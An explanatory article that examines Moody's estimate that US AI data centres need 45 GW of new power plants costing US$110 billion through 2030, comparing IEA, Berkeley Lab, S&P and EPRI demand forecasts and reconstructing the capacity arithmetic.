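# The estimate that the US AI boom needs US$110 billion (S$140 billion) of new power plants

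## What Moody's estimated, and in which currency

On 14 September 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's Ratings estimated that the AI boom will require 45 gigawatts of new generating capacity in the United States through 2030, at a cost of US$110 billion. AI models run in data centres, buildings full of servers that draw electricity day and night. US electricity demand barely grew for two decades, but data centres are now driving its biggest expansion in decades.

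The "$140b" in the headline of The Straits Times' *America's AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026) is in Singapore dollars. The newspaper is published in Singapore, where a bare dollar sign means the local currency, and the article's first sentence gives the estimate as US$110 billion (S$140 billion). Reading the headline figure as US dollars overstates the cost by 27%. The article came from the news agency Bloomberg. Income Magazine's Romanian version, *Boom-ul AI în SUA va necesita investiții de 110 miliarde de dolari*, published a day later, gives the figure as 110 billion dollars in both headline and text.

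Readers could also confuse the estimate with a separate Moody's forecast of US$90 billion to US$110 billion, which TechNode Global reported. That forecast covers what utilities across the Asia-Pacific region will spend to meet the extra demand from data centres there, not spending on American power plants.

### The reported figures

The Moody's report does not seem to be freely available, so the public sources are the Bloomberg story and retellings of it. The story combines figures from the report with figures that seem to come from an e-mail by the report's lead author, Ryan Wobbrock. The table separates them because figures in a published report have usually been checked more than figures in an e-mail to a journalist.

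| What the figure measures | Figure | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
| New generation for US data centres through 2030 | 45 GW | Moody's report |
| Cost of building it | US$110 billion | Moody's report |
| Part of it that burns natural gas | more than 30 GW | Moody's report |
| Extra gas supply for those plants | about 4 billion cubic feet (no time unit given) | Moody's report |
| Solar and energy storage | most of the remainder | Moody's report |
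| Restarted nuclear reactors | less than 5% | Moody's report |
| Data centres' electricity use in 2030 | 426 TWh, or 10% of US use, double the 2025 share | International Energy Agency forecast |
| Addition to US electricity costs | US$25 billion to US$30 billion a year | Wobbrock's e-mail |
| Part of that addition that data centres pay directly | up to US$15 billion | Wobbrock's e-mail |
| Plants built at the data centres themselves | about 30% of the build-out | Wobbrock's e-mail |

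Some of these figures need interpreting, especially the 4 billion cubic feet of gas, which is given without a period of time. Income Magazine converted it to 113 million cubic metres but didn't add a period. It is almost certainly a daily amount. Gas plants burn roughly seven cubic feet for each kilowatt-hour they produce, so 30 GW of them running at full capacity would use 4 billion cubic feet in about 19 hours. That makes the figure about right as a daily supply for plants that run most of the time, and far too small as a yearly one. An earlier Moody's report also used a daily figure, according to The American Oil & Gas Reporter's *data centers lng exports to boost 2025 natural gas prices*. It cited the pipeline company Kinder Morgan's estimate that AI and data centres would add 3 to 6 billion cubic feet of gas demand a day by 2030.

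The nuclear share is ambiguous too. The Straits Times gives it as "less than 5 per cent" after mentioning the supply that remains after gas, so it could be a share of that remainder or of the total. Income Magazine took it as a share of the total, which seems the more natural reading and would mean that restarts of closed reactors supply at most 2.25 GW.

The 30% for plants at data centres could be of the capacity (about 13.5 GW) or of the money (about US$33 billion). US$15 billion would be at least half of the added yearly cost, which is a lot for less than a third of the build-out.

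### Why a credit rating agency counts power plants

Wobbrock is a senior vice president in global project and infrastructure finance, according to the speaker list for Moody's *2026 New York Utilities Roundtable*. He has spent much of his career on the finances of American electric utilities, and joined the agency's utilities group in December 2004, according to the biography on CFA Society New York's *Ryan Wobbrock* page. His team assesses companies' credit risk, which Moody's *Credit ratings* defines as the risk that an entity may not meet its financial obligations as they come due, together with the loss if it defaults. The agency's ratings are opinions of that risk, on a scale from Aaa, the safest, to C, which usually means default with little prospect of recovery.

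Power plants matter to such a judgment because utilities build them largely with borrowed money and earn it back slowly through customers' bills. State regulators decide which costs a regulated utility may recover and from which customers, a process called rate-making, and they can refuse a utility's request. *Potential for higher energy costs spurs efforts to address affordability concerns* (Moody's, 2024) describes a case in Connecticut, where the United Illuminating Company asked for a revenue increase of US$131 million over three years. In August 2023 the state regulator allowed it US$23 million over one year, citing affordability for customers among its reasons. A lender to that utility had good reason to care how much the regulator thought households could afford. The figure for yearly electricity costs that accompanies the Moody's estimate is therefore partly a measure of how hard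 the regulators' decisions will be.

The other danger is that a utility builds a gas plant for a data centre campus and the developer then cancels the campus or closes it after a few years. The utility still owes the money for the plant, and its shareholders or its other customers have to absorb the unpaid part, known as a stranded cost. Utility Dive reported a Moody's warning in 2024 that utilities without proper safeguards face credit risk if the new demand does not appear. Moody's *Data centers*, an overview of the agency's research, also lists overbuilding among the industry's main risks and describes US utilities as taking steps to protect themselves. Where a developer builds its own plant, the developer and its lenders bear more of this risk.

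Moody's stated the purpose most openly in a similar estimate for Malaysia, three days after the American one. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center growth to drive power investment, says Moody's* (2026), the agency expects Malaysian utilities and independent producers to need at least 14 to 17 GW of new power plants over a decade, at a cost of 80 billion to 95 billion ringgit (the lower figure is about US$19.5 billion). Its conclusion for lenders is that growth will help the utilities' credit in the long run if they carry out the projects well, but until then "financial leverage of the rated utilities will rise", which leaves them less room to borrow if something else goes wrong.

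Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in January 2026 Moody's expected at least US$3 trillion to flow into data centre-related investments over five years, including servers, buildings and new power capacity, with heavy use of the credit markets. The US$110 billion for American power plants is less than 4% of that.

This affects how much precision to expect from the estimate, but doesn't make it wrong. A lender wants to know roughly how much debt is coming, who will carry it and what could stop them repaying, so it hardly matters whether the plants cost US$110 billion or US$120 billion. Moody's states in a standard notice attached to its research that its opinions "are not statements of current or historical fact". In the same notice, as printed in its 2024 report, it discloses that most of the companies whose debt it rates pay it for the rating. Rating agencies ordinarily work this way,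 and although many of the utilities in question are Moody's customers, nothing in the reported figures suggests that this biased the estimate.

### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and kinds of plant

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a data centre uses it, like the speed of a car. One GW is roughly the output of a traditional nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of electricity, like the distance the car has covered. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *The AI Power Surge* that a new data centre can demand as much as 1 GW of constant power, and that operators try to run such sites around the clock. A data centre that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh. The Moody's estimate starts from an amount (426 TWh) and ends with a rate (45 GW), so comparing the two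 requires a conversion.

Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment, and the 45 GW is a capacity figure. Converting it to annual output depends on the capacity factor, which is what a plant produces in a year as a share of what it would produce running at full capacity all year. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25%, which is about normal for a large one in the United States, produces 2.19 TWh a year, so it would take four of them to generate as much as the 1 GW data centre consumes. A 1 GW battery can also count as a gigawatt of capacity, but it generates no electricity and gives back slightly less than it takes in.

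A power plant is dispatchable if its operator can turn it up or down on demand. When demand rises on a winter evening, the operator of a gas plant can burn more gas, but a solar farm can supply more only from a battery charged earlier. Without batteries, even four solar farms couldn't power a data centre at midnight. Dispatchability matters to data centres because they need steady power. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), from Bloomberg's energy research arm, gives two reasons why renewables have played an extremely limited role in the plants that developers plan for themselves: they are less dispatchable, and they take up land.

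Those plants are the on-site generation in the Moody's figures, also called behind-the-meter generation because the electricity reaches the servers without going through the utility's meter. A developer that has finished a building but faces a wait of several years for a grid connection can put gas turbines on its own land and start earning money from the computers sooner. According to BloombergNEF, this is the main attraction, and developers intend many of the plants as a stopgap until the grid connection arrives, though owners may find it cheaper to keep running them once they are built.

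### From a demand forecast to a dollar figure

The Straits Times reports that Moody's based its projection on the International Energy Agency's forecast of data centre demand, which is the only part of the method that is public. Bloomberg did not report the capacity factors Moody's used, its price for each type of plant, or the year from which it counts new plants. But any estimate of this kind has to follow certain steps, and the reported figures can be matched to them. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, so if the growth in demand were a fifth smaller, the gigawatts and the dollars would also fall by about a fifth, other things being equal.

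1. **Electricity demand.** Somebody forecasts how much electricity data centres will use. Moody's borrowed this number, 426 TWh in 2030, from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris. In Malaysia it likewise leaned on a projection from outside, the government's.

2. **Plants needed.** The forecast covers all the electricity data centres will use in 2030, including what existing plants already supply to them. An analyst has to take out the part that needs no new plant, convert the rest from terawatt-hours to gigawatts with a capacity factor, and allow a margin for breakdowns and for the hours of highest demand. The reported result is 45 GW.

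3. **Choice of fuel.** Steps two and three depend on each other, since a gigawatt of solar yields far less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of gas can. Moody's has gas at more than 30 GW, or over two-thirds of the total.

4. **Construction cost.** Each type of plant has a price per gigawatt. Dividing US$110 billion by 45 GW gives an average of about US$2.4 billion, which is arithmetic on the reported totals and not a price that Moody's is known to have used. The same division for Malaysia gives about US$1.4 billion. A gap that wide between two estimates from one agency in one week shows how much the answer owes to local prices and to the mix of plants.

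5. **Yearly cost.** Building a plant is a single expense, but customers pay for it over decades, along with interest, fuel and upkeep. The reported US$25 billion to US$30 billion a year belongs here, and so does the question of who pays it.

6. **Chance of being built.** Developers announce more data centres than they finish, and power plants run late. Wobbrock told Bloomberg that data centre development is increasingly outrunning the grid's ability to add generation and connections. Whether his team reduced the 45 GW to allow for that, or counted every plant the demand forecast implies, Bloomberg did not report.

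## How much electricity data centres will use in 2030

Moody's used the International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecast that US data centres will use 426 TWh in 2030. The IEA first published that forecast in April 2025 and kept it a year later. Other forecasters have raised theirs a good deal in the meantime, and 426 TWh is now near the bottom of the range of forecasts.

### How the IEA builds the forecast

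The IEA starts by counting servers, the machines that store and process data. They use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage drives use about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses about 7% at an efficient site run by a large technology company and over 30% at an inefficient corporate one. An analyst who knows how many servers manufacturers will ship, and how much power each one draws, can therefore estimate most of the electricity that data centres will use.

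An annex to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) sets out the method. The IEA takes yearly server shipments from the market research firm IDC, whose projections run to 2028, and checks them against data from other firms. The shipments that matter most are of accelerators, the graphics processors and similar chips that train and run AI models. The IEA expects these to more than double between 2025 and 2030. It then works out the average power that a server draws:

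E = (Pmax − Pidle) × u + Pidle

Pmax is the most power the server draws in operation, Pidle is what it draws while doing no useful work, and u is its utilisation, the share of its computing capacity in use. A hypothetical server that draws 10 kilowatts at most and 3 kilowatts when idle would average 7.2 kilowatts at 60% utilisation and 8.6 at 80%. Two analysts who agree on the number of servers can therefore differ by about a fifth on the electricity if they assume different utilisation.

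Next the IEA adds storage and network equipment and multiplies the total by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The IEA expects the US ratio to fall from 1.30 in 2025 to 1.23 in 2030 as cooling becomes more efficient. It expects American computing equipment to use 345 TWh in 2030. Multiplying this by 1.23 gives 424 TWh, which matches the published 426 TWh apart from rounding. Without the improvement in cooling, the total would be about 24 TWh higher.

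The IEA forecasts the number of servers worldwide and divides them among regions using IDC's regional breakdown, local data centre revenues, lists of planned projects and a measure of how digital each economy is. The US figure could therefore be too low if the world buys more servers than expected, or if a larger share of them goes to the US.

The same tables put the installed capacity of US data centres at 52 GW in 2025 and 100 GW in 2030. Running at full power all year, data centres with 100 GW of capacity would use 876 TWh, more than twice the forecast. The IEA assumes a capacity factor of 49%, meaning that data centres use 49% of the electricity they would use if their equipment always ran at its full rating. Data centres operate day and night, but servers rarely draw their full rated power and many are partly idle at any moment.

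### The same US figure in two editions

The IEA publishes three alternatives to its central forecast, the Base Case, because nobody can know how fast companies will adopt AI. In April 2026, it revised all three but barely changed the Base Case.

| Case | What it assumes | World use in 2030, April 2025 edition | World use in 2030, April 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and suppliers overcome the shortages | 1,264 TWh | 1,008 TWh |
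| Base | The IEA's central view | 946 TWh | 945 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI, met with less electricity | 792 TWh | 868 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, and delays to construction | 669 TWh | 833 TWh |

The IEA narrowed the gap between its highest and lowest cases from 595 TWh to 175 TWh. It lowered the highest case because shortages had worsened, and raised the lowest because companies were investing so heavily and adopting heavier uses of AI. The tightest shortage was of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of conventional memory, whose market price rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new factory takes about two years to start up. The IEA cites analysts who think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through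 2027. The Base Case assumes broadly the same amount, so there is little room for faster growth in the next year or two. The IEA sees more room for higher-than-expected electricity use after 2030.

The IEA publishes these alternatives only for the whole world. If US use changed in proportion to global use, it would range from about 376 TWh to about 454 TWh across the April 2026 cases.

Moody's most likely used the April 2026 update of the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). For the United States, both editions give the same 2030 figures for installed capacity, cooling overhead and electricity use (426 TWh), so the number alone doesn't identify the edition. However, The Straits Times reported that data centres' share of US electricity would double from its 2025 level, and only the update has a 2025 figure, 224 TWh. The original edition has no figure between 2024 (183 TWh) and 2030. The IEA's *World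 Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) appeared on 19 November, two months too late for Moody's to use. Because the update left the US figures for 2030 unchanged, that forecast dates from April 2025.

The IEA estimates that US data centres used 224 TWh of electricity in 2025, 22% more than in 2024. Steady growth from 183 TWh in 2024 to the forecast 426 TWh in 2030 would have put them at about 211 TWh in 2025. The IEA did not change its 2030 forecast, which now implies slower growth of a little under 14% a year. Their annual use rose by 41 TWh in 2025 and would have to rise by an average of 40 TWh in each of the next five years to match the forecast. If growth instead continued at 22% a year, they would use about 615 TWh in 2030. One year is a poor basis for a trend, but the forecast does depend on the US boom no longer accelerating.

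The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that total US electricity demand will grow by nearly 2% a year, with data centres responsible for around half of the increase. Total demand would then be roughly 400 TWh higher by 2030. The data centre forecast of 202 TWh of growth is consistent with that share.

### Higher forecasts

The most awkward comparison for the IEA comes from the laboratory whose method it borrowed. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), published in June, forecasts 649 TWh in 2030. Researchers at this US government laboratory in California spent two decades developing the approach of counting equipment shipments and multiplying by power per device. They also tested how far their answer moves when one assumption changes:

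- Fewer installations of computing equipment than they expect would bring it down to 578 TWh.
- A shorter working life for AI chips would give 590 TWh.
- More shipments of specialised graphics chips would raise it slightly, to 664 TWh.
- Higher idle power and utilisation for AI servers would raise it to 782 TWh.

They combined these with other uncertainties and arrived at a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The IEA's projection of 426 TWh is 95 TWh below the low end of that range.

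451 Research, a technology research firm owned by S&P Global, forecasts even higher use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives a base forecast of 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. *Soaring data center demand for power spurs coal, natural gas, and nuclear* (Jaffe, 2025) described 728 TWh as S&P Global's low-end forecast, so the company may have a higher one too.

451 Research also publishes a forecast in gigawatts. In June 2025 it expected US data centres to need 117.1 GW of grid power in 2030, and by September it expected 134.4 GW (S&P Global, 2025). S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives the April 2026 forecast as 183.2 GW, 56% more than the firm had forecast ten months earlier. The firm had some reason to revise upward, since it had expected 58 GW for the end of 2025 and the total was about 64.4 GW. Chris Taylor,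 who runs the battery developer GridStor and would profit from high demand, doubted the new forecast. He told S&P Global, "I'll take the under on the estimate", though he thought even the low end shockingly large.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centres will use between 9% and 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. Marshall (2026) reported in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that these estimates were about 60% higher than EPRI's figures from two years earlier.

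| Forecast | Date | 2025 | 2030 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Base Case | April 2026 | 224 TWh | 426 TWh | Electricity used by data centres of all sizes, forecast from server shipments |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reference case | June 2026 | not given | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) | Electricity used, forecast from equipment shipments |
| S&P Global, 451 Research base forecast | by December 2025 | 366 TWh | 728 TWh | Electricity demand from data centres |
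| S&P Global, 451 Research grid power forecast | April 2026 | 64.4 GW | 183.2 GW | Grid power supplied to hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining sites |
| EPRI, low to high scenarios | February 2026 | 4% to 5% of US electricity | 9% to 17% of US electricity | Share of electricity used, forecast from operating, unfinished and announced sites |

The forecasts for 2030 differ more in terawatt-hours than in percentage shares. The Moody's estimate goes with a 10% share for data centres, and the Berkeley researchers' central share is 11.8%. The IEA's 426 TWh is 10% of about 4,300 TWh, while the Berkeley researchers' 649 TWh is 11.8% of 5,500 TWh, a much larger national total. The IEA's figure would be under 8% of that larger total.

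### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different figures for current use. 451 Research puts US data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 366 TWh, 142 TWh more than the IEA's figure of 224 TWh. No public meter records the total, so both figures are estimates. The forecast growth rates are similar, with 451 Research's total almost exactly doubling by 2030 and the IEA's rising by 90%. If the IEA's 2025 figure grew as fast as 451 Research's, it would reach only about 446 TWh in 2030. The higher starting point still matters for power plants, because the same percentage growth from a larger base requires more new electricity. 451 Research's forecast adds 362 TWh over the five years, while the IEA's adds 202 TWh.

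Differences in definition explain less of this gap than might be expected. The IEA's model covers three kinds of data centre: hyperscale sites (enormous ones run by companies such as Amazon and Google), sites that rent out space or computers, and enterprise sites, which companies run for themselves. 451 Research's grid power figures, in gigawatts, include cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA's model doesn't, but leave out enterprise sites, which by the IEA's estimate use almost a quarter of the electricity that data centres consume worldwide. If the firm's terawatt-hour figures follow the same definition, crypto mining can explain part of the gap only if it uses more electricity than the missing enterprise sites.

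How hard the equipment works seems to matter more. 451 Research's 366 TWh is about two-thirds of what its gigawatts could supply in a full year, against roughly half in the IEA's tables. This comparison is rough, because the gigawatts are a year-end figure and the coverage may differ. But the same assumption also moved the Berkeley forecast most. Raising idle power and utilisation added 133 TWh, while shipping more graphics chips added only 15 TWh. How busy the servers are can therefore matter as much to demand as how many data centres companies build, which is the main subject of the public argument.

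A forecast of the gigawatts that utilities will have to make available can be much higher than the IEA's forecast without being wrong. The IEA counts only installed equipment, but a utility has to plan for the whole grid connection, and a developer often arranges a larger connection than it needs at first and fills the building with servers over several years. 451 Research's forecast of 183.2 GW could mean about 790 TWh of electricity at the IEA's capacity factor, or about 990 TWh at the one implied by the firm's own earlier forecasts. Multiplying 183.2 GW by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 1,600 TWh, which overstates consumption because it assumes that all of the capacity is in full use all year.

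Finally, the forecasts start from different data. EPRI starts from state-level data on sites that are operating, under construction or announced. This includes projects that a worldwide chip forecast would miss, but developers announce far more than they build. In Texas alone, requests for large new connections reached more than twice the state's record peak demand. Starting from chips avoids that problem, because companies can't install servers that nobody has made, but the IEA's main shipment projections stop in 2028.

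Chip supply is also a check on the highest numbers. To reach 183.2 GW, the United States would have to add almost 24 GW of data centre power every year from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting cooling at the IEA's ratio leaves about 19 GW a year for computing equipment. If most of that were AI servers, the country would need about three-quarters of the 25 GW a year that memory makers can support worldwide through 2027. But the IEA expects it to take a little under half of the world's new computing capacity. The 183.2 GW is therefore more plausible as the power utilities will have lined up than as the power servers will be drawing.

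### Falling energy per task, and heavier tasks

AI is becoming more efficient faster than almost any other use of energy. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Leading AI chips do 30% to 40% more computation per watt each year, but more of the gain comes from software. According to research the IEA cites, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Simple questions now take so little electricity that replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a short AI answer would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today.

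But people are also asking AI to do much more. An AI agent works in many steps, calls other software and checks its own results. In the IEA's indicative figures, a short text answer from a medium-sized model takes about 0.05 watt-hours, while a task for an agent that reasons at length takes about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. These figures cover only the graphics processors, and the agent's task involves just four to six calls to the model, so they give only an order of magnitude. If efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, a user who switched from asking questions to running agents would offset three years of those gains. Agents can also run unattended, so the hours in a person's day no longer limit how much AI that person uses.

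The forecast depends heavily on agents, video generation and other new, heavy uses catching on. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) points out that today's data centres could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Ordinary chatbot conversations could never fill the data centres that companies plan to build. If customers won't pay for the heavier uses, the projected growth in electricity demand won't happen.

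So far, growth in AI use has outweighed gains in efficiency. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% worldwide in 2025, even as the energy used per task fell sharply. Cheaper AI attracts more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient.

Because the IEA bases its forecast on the number of servers rather than the number of tasks, a sudden breakthrough in efficiency would probably not lower the 426 TWh figure much before 2030. A more efficient AI model reduces the forecast only if companies respond by buying fewer servers or leaving more of them idle. While chips are scarce, companies are more likely to give the spare capacity to other customers. In the IEA's High Efficiency case, stronger efficiency cut worldwide use in 2030 by 16% in the 2025 edition, but by only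 8% in the 2026 edition. An 8% saving would take the US figure from 426 TWh to about 391 TWh, a much smaller change than the gap between the IEA and Berkeley laboratory estimates.

### How the 426 TWh looks now

The 426 TWh figure is plausible, but it looks more like a low case than a central one. The strongest evidence is the higher Berkeley forecast, which can't be explained by speculative project lists or by confusion between connected power and electricity used. Its researchers count equipment, as the IEA does, but they concentrate on the United States and published two months after the IEA's update. The IEA's model also takes its server lifetimes, idle power and utilisation rates from the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 work, which the laboratory has since replaced. Scaling up the US figure to match even the IEA's most optimistic case gives 454 TWh, still well below the 521 TWh at the bottom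 of the Berkeley range. An IEA range of about 10% either side seems too narrow, because other forecasters have had to revise their central figures by far more.

The IEA nevertheless has good reasons to be cautious. Memory chips are scarce, grid connections are slow, and it estimates that the data centres in its forecast will cost US$3.9 trillion worldwide between 2026 and 2030, more than their owners can pay without borrowing. Those obstacles could hold the United States below 649 TWh. A figure between the two forecasts, 426 TWh and the equivalent of 183 GW, fits the evidence better than either.

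*Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (BloombergNEF, 11 November 2026) is the main new evidence since Moody's published in September, and it points in the same direction. It projects that data centres worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about twice the 1,193 TWh in the IEA's Base Case for that year and well above the 1,637 TWh in its Lift-Off case. BloombergNEF describes this as almost a quadrupling, which implies a starting level of around 600 TWh, higher than the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025.

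Deriving a US figure for 2030 from this takes some guesswork. If the quadrupling started in 2025 and growth were steady, the world's data centres would use roughly 1,180 TWh in 2030, a quarter more than the IEA expects. If America kept its 45% share from the IEA's forecast, it would use about 530 TWh, just inside the Berkeley range. But BloombergNEF also reports that grid constraints are delaying connections and holding up projects in the United States and Europe, which supports the IEA's argument about the next few years. The *World Energy Outlook 2026* is the natural place to look for a newer IEA figure.

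If data centres used 530 TWh in 2030 instead of 426 TWh, their total use would be about a quarter higher, but the growth that new power plants have to supply would be about 50% higher. Measured from the IEA's 224 TWh in 2025, that growth would be about 306 TWh instead of 202 TWh. The capacity needed and its cost would rise roughly in proportion.

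## How many gigawatts of power plants that demand requires

The 426 TWh forecast for 2030 equals an average draw of 48.6 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. The similarity to Moody's 45 GW figure is a coincidence, because existing plants already supply about half of that electricity and new plants need to cover only the growth.

The IEA's figures put that growth at 243 TWh from 2024, or 202 TWh from 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average new demand of 27.7 GW or 23.1 GW. The Straits Times compares 2030 with 2025, so the lower figure is the more likely basis, and 45 GW is almost twice that.

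### From 23 GW of demand to 45 GW of plants

Moody's method for this step isn't public, so the calculation below reconstructs the estimate from typical planning assumptions. It tests whether 45 GW is reasonable, but Moody's may have reached that figure differently.

Data centres need enough power for their busiest hours. The IEA puts their load factor, which is their average draw as a share of their highest draw, at roughly 75% to 90%. The 49% capacity factor in the agency's tables is lower because it compares average draw with the equipment's full rating. At a load factor of 80%, an average of 23.1 GW means a peak of 28.8 GW. Power lines lose about 5% of the electricity, so the plants have to send out 30.3 GW.

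Grid operators also keep more capacity than the highest demand they expect, because some plants will be out of service when a heat wave arrives and the heat wave may be worse than forecast. This extra capacity is called the reserve margin, and a common American target is about 15% of peak demand. Adding it brings the total to 34.9 GW.

Solar panels and batteries probably account for the other 10 GW. Planners give each plant a capacity credit, which is the share of its capacity they count on in the hours when the grid is most likely to run short. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% may get a credit of only 10% if those hours fall after sunset. The credit also shrinks as more solar joins the grid, because once there are enough solar farms to meet demand on hot afternoons, the risk of a shortage moves to other hours. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues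 (2025) at Duke University, notes that this shift has already begun in markets with a lot of renewable power. Batteries get more credit than solar because they can discharge in the evening, but a four-hour battery can't cover a long winter night.

Moody's reported mix could just meet the data centres' need for 34.9 GW if it has 30 GW of gas, 2.25 GW of restarted nuclear reactors, 8 GW of solar and 4.75 GW of batteries. The solar and battery figures are guesses, because Bloomberg gave no split between them. If planners count gas and nuclear in full, solar at 10% and batteries at half, the total is 35.4 GW. The plants could also produce enough electricity over the year if the gas plants ran at about two-thirds of their capacity, which is realistic for efficient ones.

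The close match depends partly on the assumptions chosen. A 90% load factor would reduce the requirement to 31 GW, while a 75% load factor would raise it to 37 GW. Counting the full capacity of gas plants may also overstate how much power they can be relied on to supply. The IEA reports that PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from Virginia to Illinois, has lowered the credit it gives to parts of its gas fleet.

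Moody's could also have reached nearly the same answer by simply assuming one gigawatt of new power plants for each gigawatt of new data centres. The IEA expects the installed capacity of US data centres to grow by 48 GW between 2025 and 2030.

### Why plants at the data centre need a larger margin

The reserve margin works because thousands of plants share it. If a gas turbine fails in Ohio, other plants across the region make up the loss. A data centre that runs on its own turbines has to keep all its spares on site. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves. A data centre drawing 1 GW would therefore need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, compared with about 1.2 GW of grid plants under the assumptions above.

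The difference comes from how often turbines are unavailable and how little interruption data centres accept. According to the IEA, a gas turbine is available for 85% to 95% of the year once breakdowns and maintenance are taken out, while data centres typically aim to have power for at least 99.999% of it. That allows about five minutes without power a year. Consider a site that needs 1 GW at all times and buys turbines of 100 megawatts (0.1 GW) each. If each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, ordinary probability gives these results:

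| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Time per year with fewer than ten available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | about 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | just under 4 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

The site needs six spare turbines to reach its target. If it used 200-megawatt turbines, it would need ten turbines in total, or 2 GW, because each failure would take out a fifth of the supply. In the IEA's analysis, using turbines that are available 85% of the time instead of 95% raises the capacity needed by 25% to 45%.

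Real sites can need less or more backup than this example. Few data centres draw their full load all year, and managers can schedule maintenance for quiet periods. But turbines on one site often depend on a single gas pipeline, and spare turbines don't help if it fails. The IEA suggests using turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or adding separate diesel generators.

On-site plants usually need batteries too, to cover changes in demand that are too fast for the generators to follow. The IEA cites a block of AI training computers whose power use rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting, and can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute.

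The 45 GW estimate therefore looks a little tight, and Moody's doesn't seem to have padded it. If Moody's 30% for on-site plants refers to capacity, those plants total 13.5 GW and could reliably serve only about 8 to 10 GW of demand. The grid would have to serve the other 18 to 21 GW, which requires 22 to 25 GW of dependable capacity after allowing for losses and reserves. If all the on-site plants burn gas, the rest of the mix above provides about 22 GW of that. This leaves a shortfall of between roughly zero and 3 GW. Moody's figure for gas is "more than 30 GW", and the capacity above 30 GW could cover the gap.

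### Whether existing plants could do more of the work

The country already has many power plants standing idle, because utilities build for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year and demand is far lower most of the time. If data centres could use less power in those few peak hours, existing plants could supply them for the rest of the year, and fewer new plants might be needed.

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand this would make room for. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in each area, which together serve 95% of US peak demand. Average demand in these areas was 53% of the peak. For each area, the researchers assumed that the existing system could serve no more than the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years. They then added a constant new demand to every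 hour and calculated how much of it would have to be cut to stay within those limits. They adjusted the size of the new demand until the cuts equalled a chosen share of the electricity it could use in a year.

| Share of the new demand's yearly electricity cut | New demand the system could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
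| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The new customers would keep at least half their power in 88% of the hours affected by cuts. A 0.25% cut is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Even that smallest cut would make room for 76 GW, far more than the 29 GW peak demand from the growth that the IEA forecasts. Taken at face value, the study suggests that flexible data centres would need no new plants by 2030. The IEA similarly found that current electricity systems would have room for all the new data centres it expects through 2035 if they were flexible for between 0.1% and 1% of the hours in a year.

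Norris and his co-authors call their result a first-order estimate and say it does not show that the country can avoid building plants for peak hours or expanding the grid. Their model leaves out transmission lines, so the national total could include an idle plant in Arizona that cannot supply a data centre in Virginia because no line connects them. PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, could take 13.3 GW at the smallest cut, and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, could take 6.5 GW. The model also leaves out how fast plants can change their output, and it assumes that risk is greatest when demand is highest, which is becoming less true as solar grows.

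Some of the model's assumptions make the estimate too low. It assumes the system can serve no more than the highest demand of the past nine years, but utilities keep a reserve above that level. It also assumes data centres draw constant power. Their demand actually varies, so the cuts they need would be smaller than the model finds.

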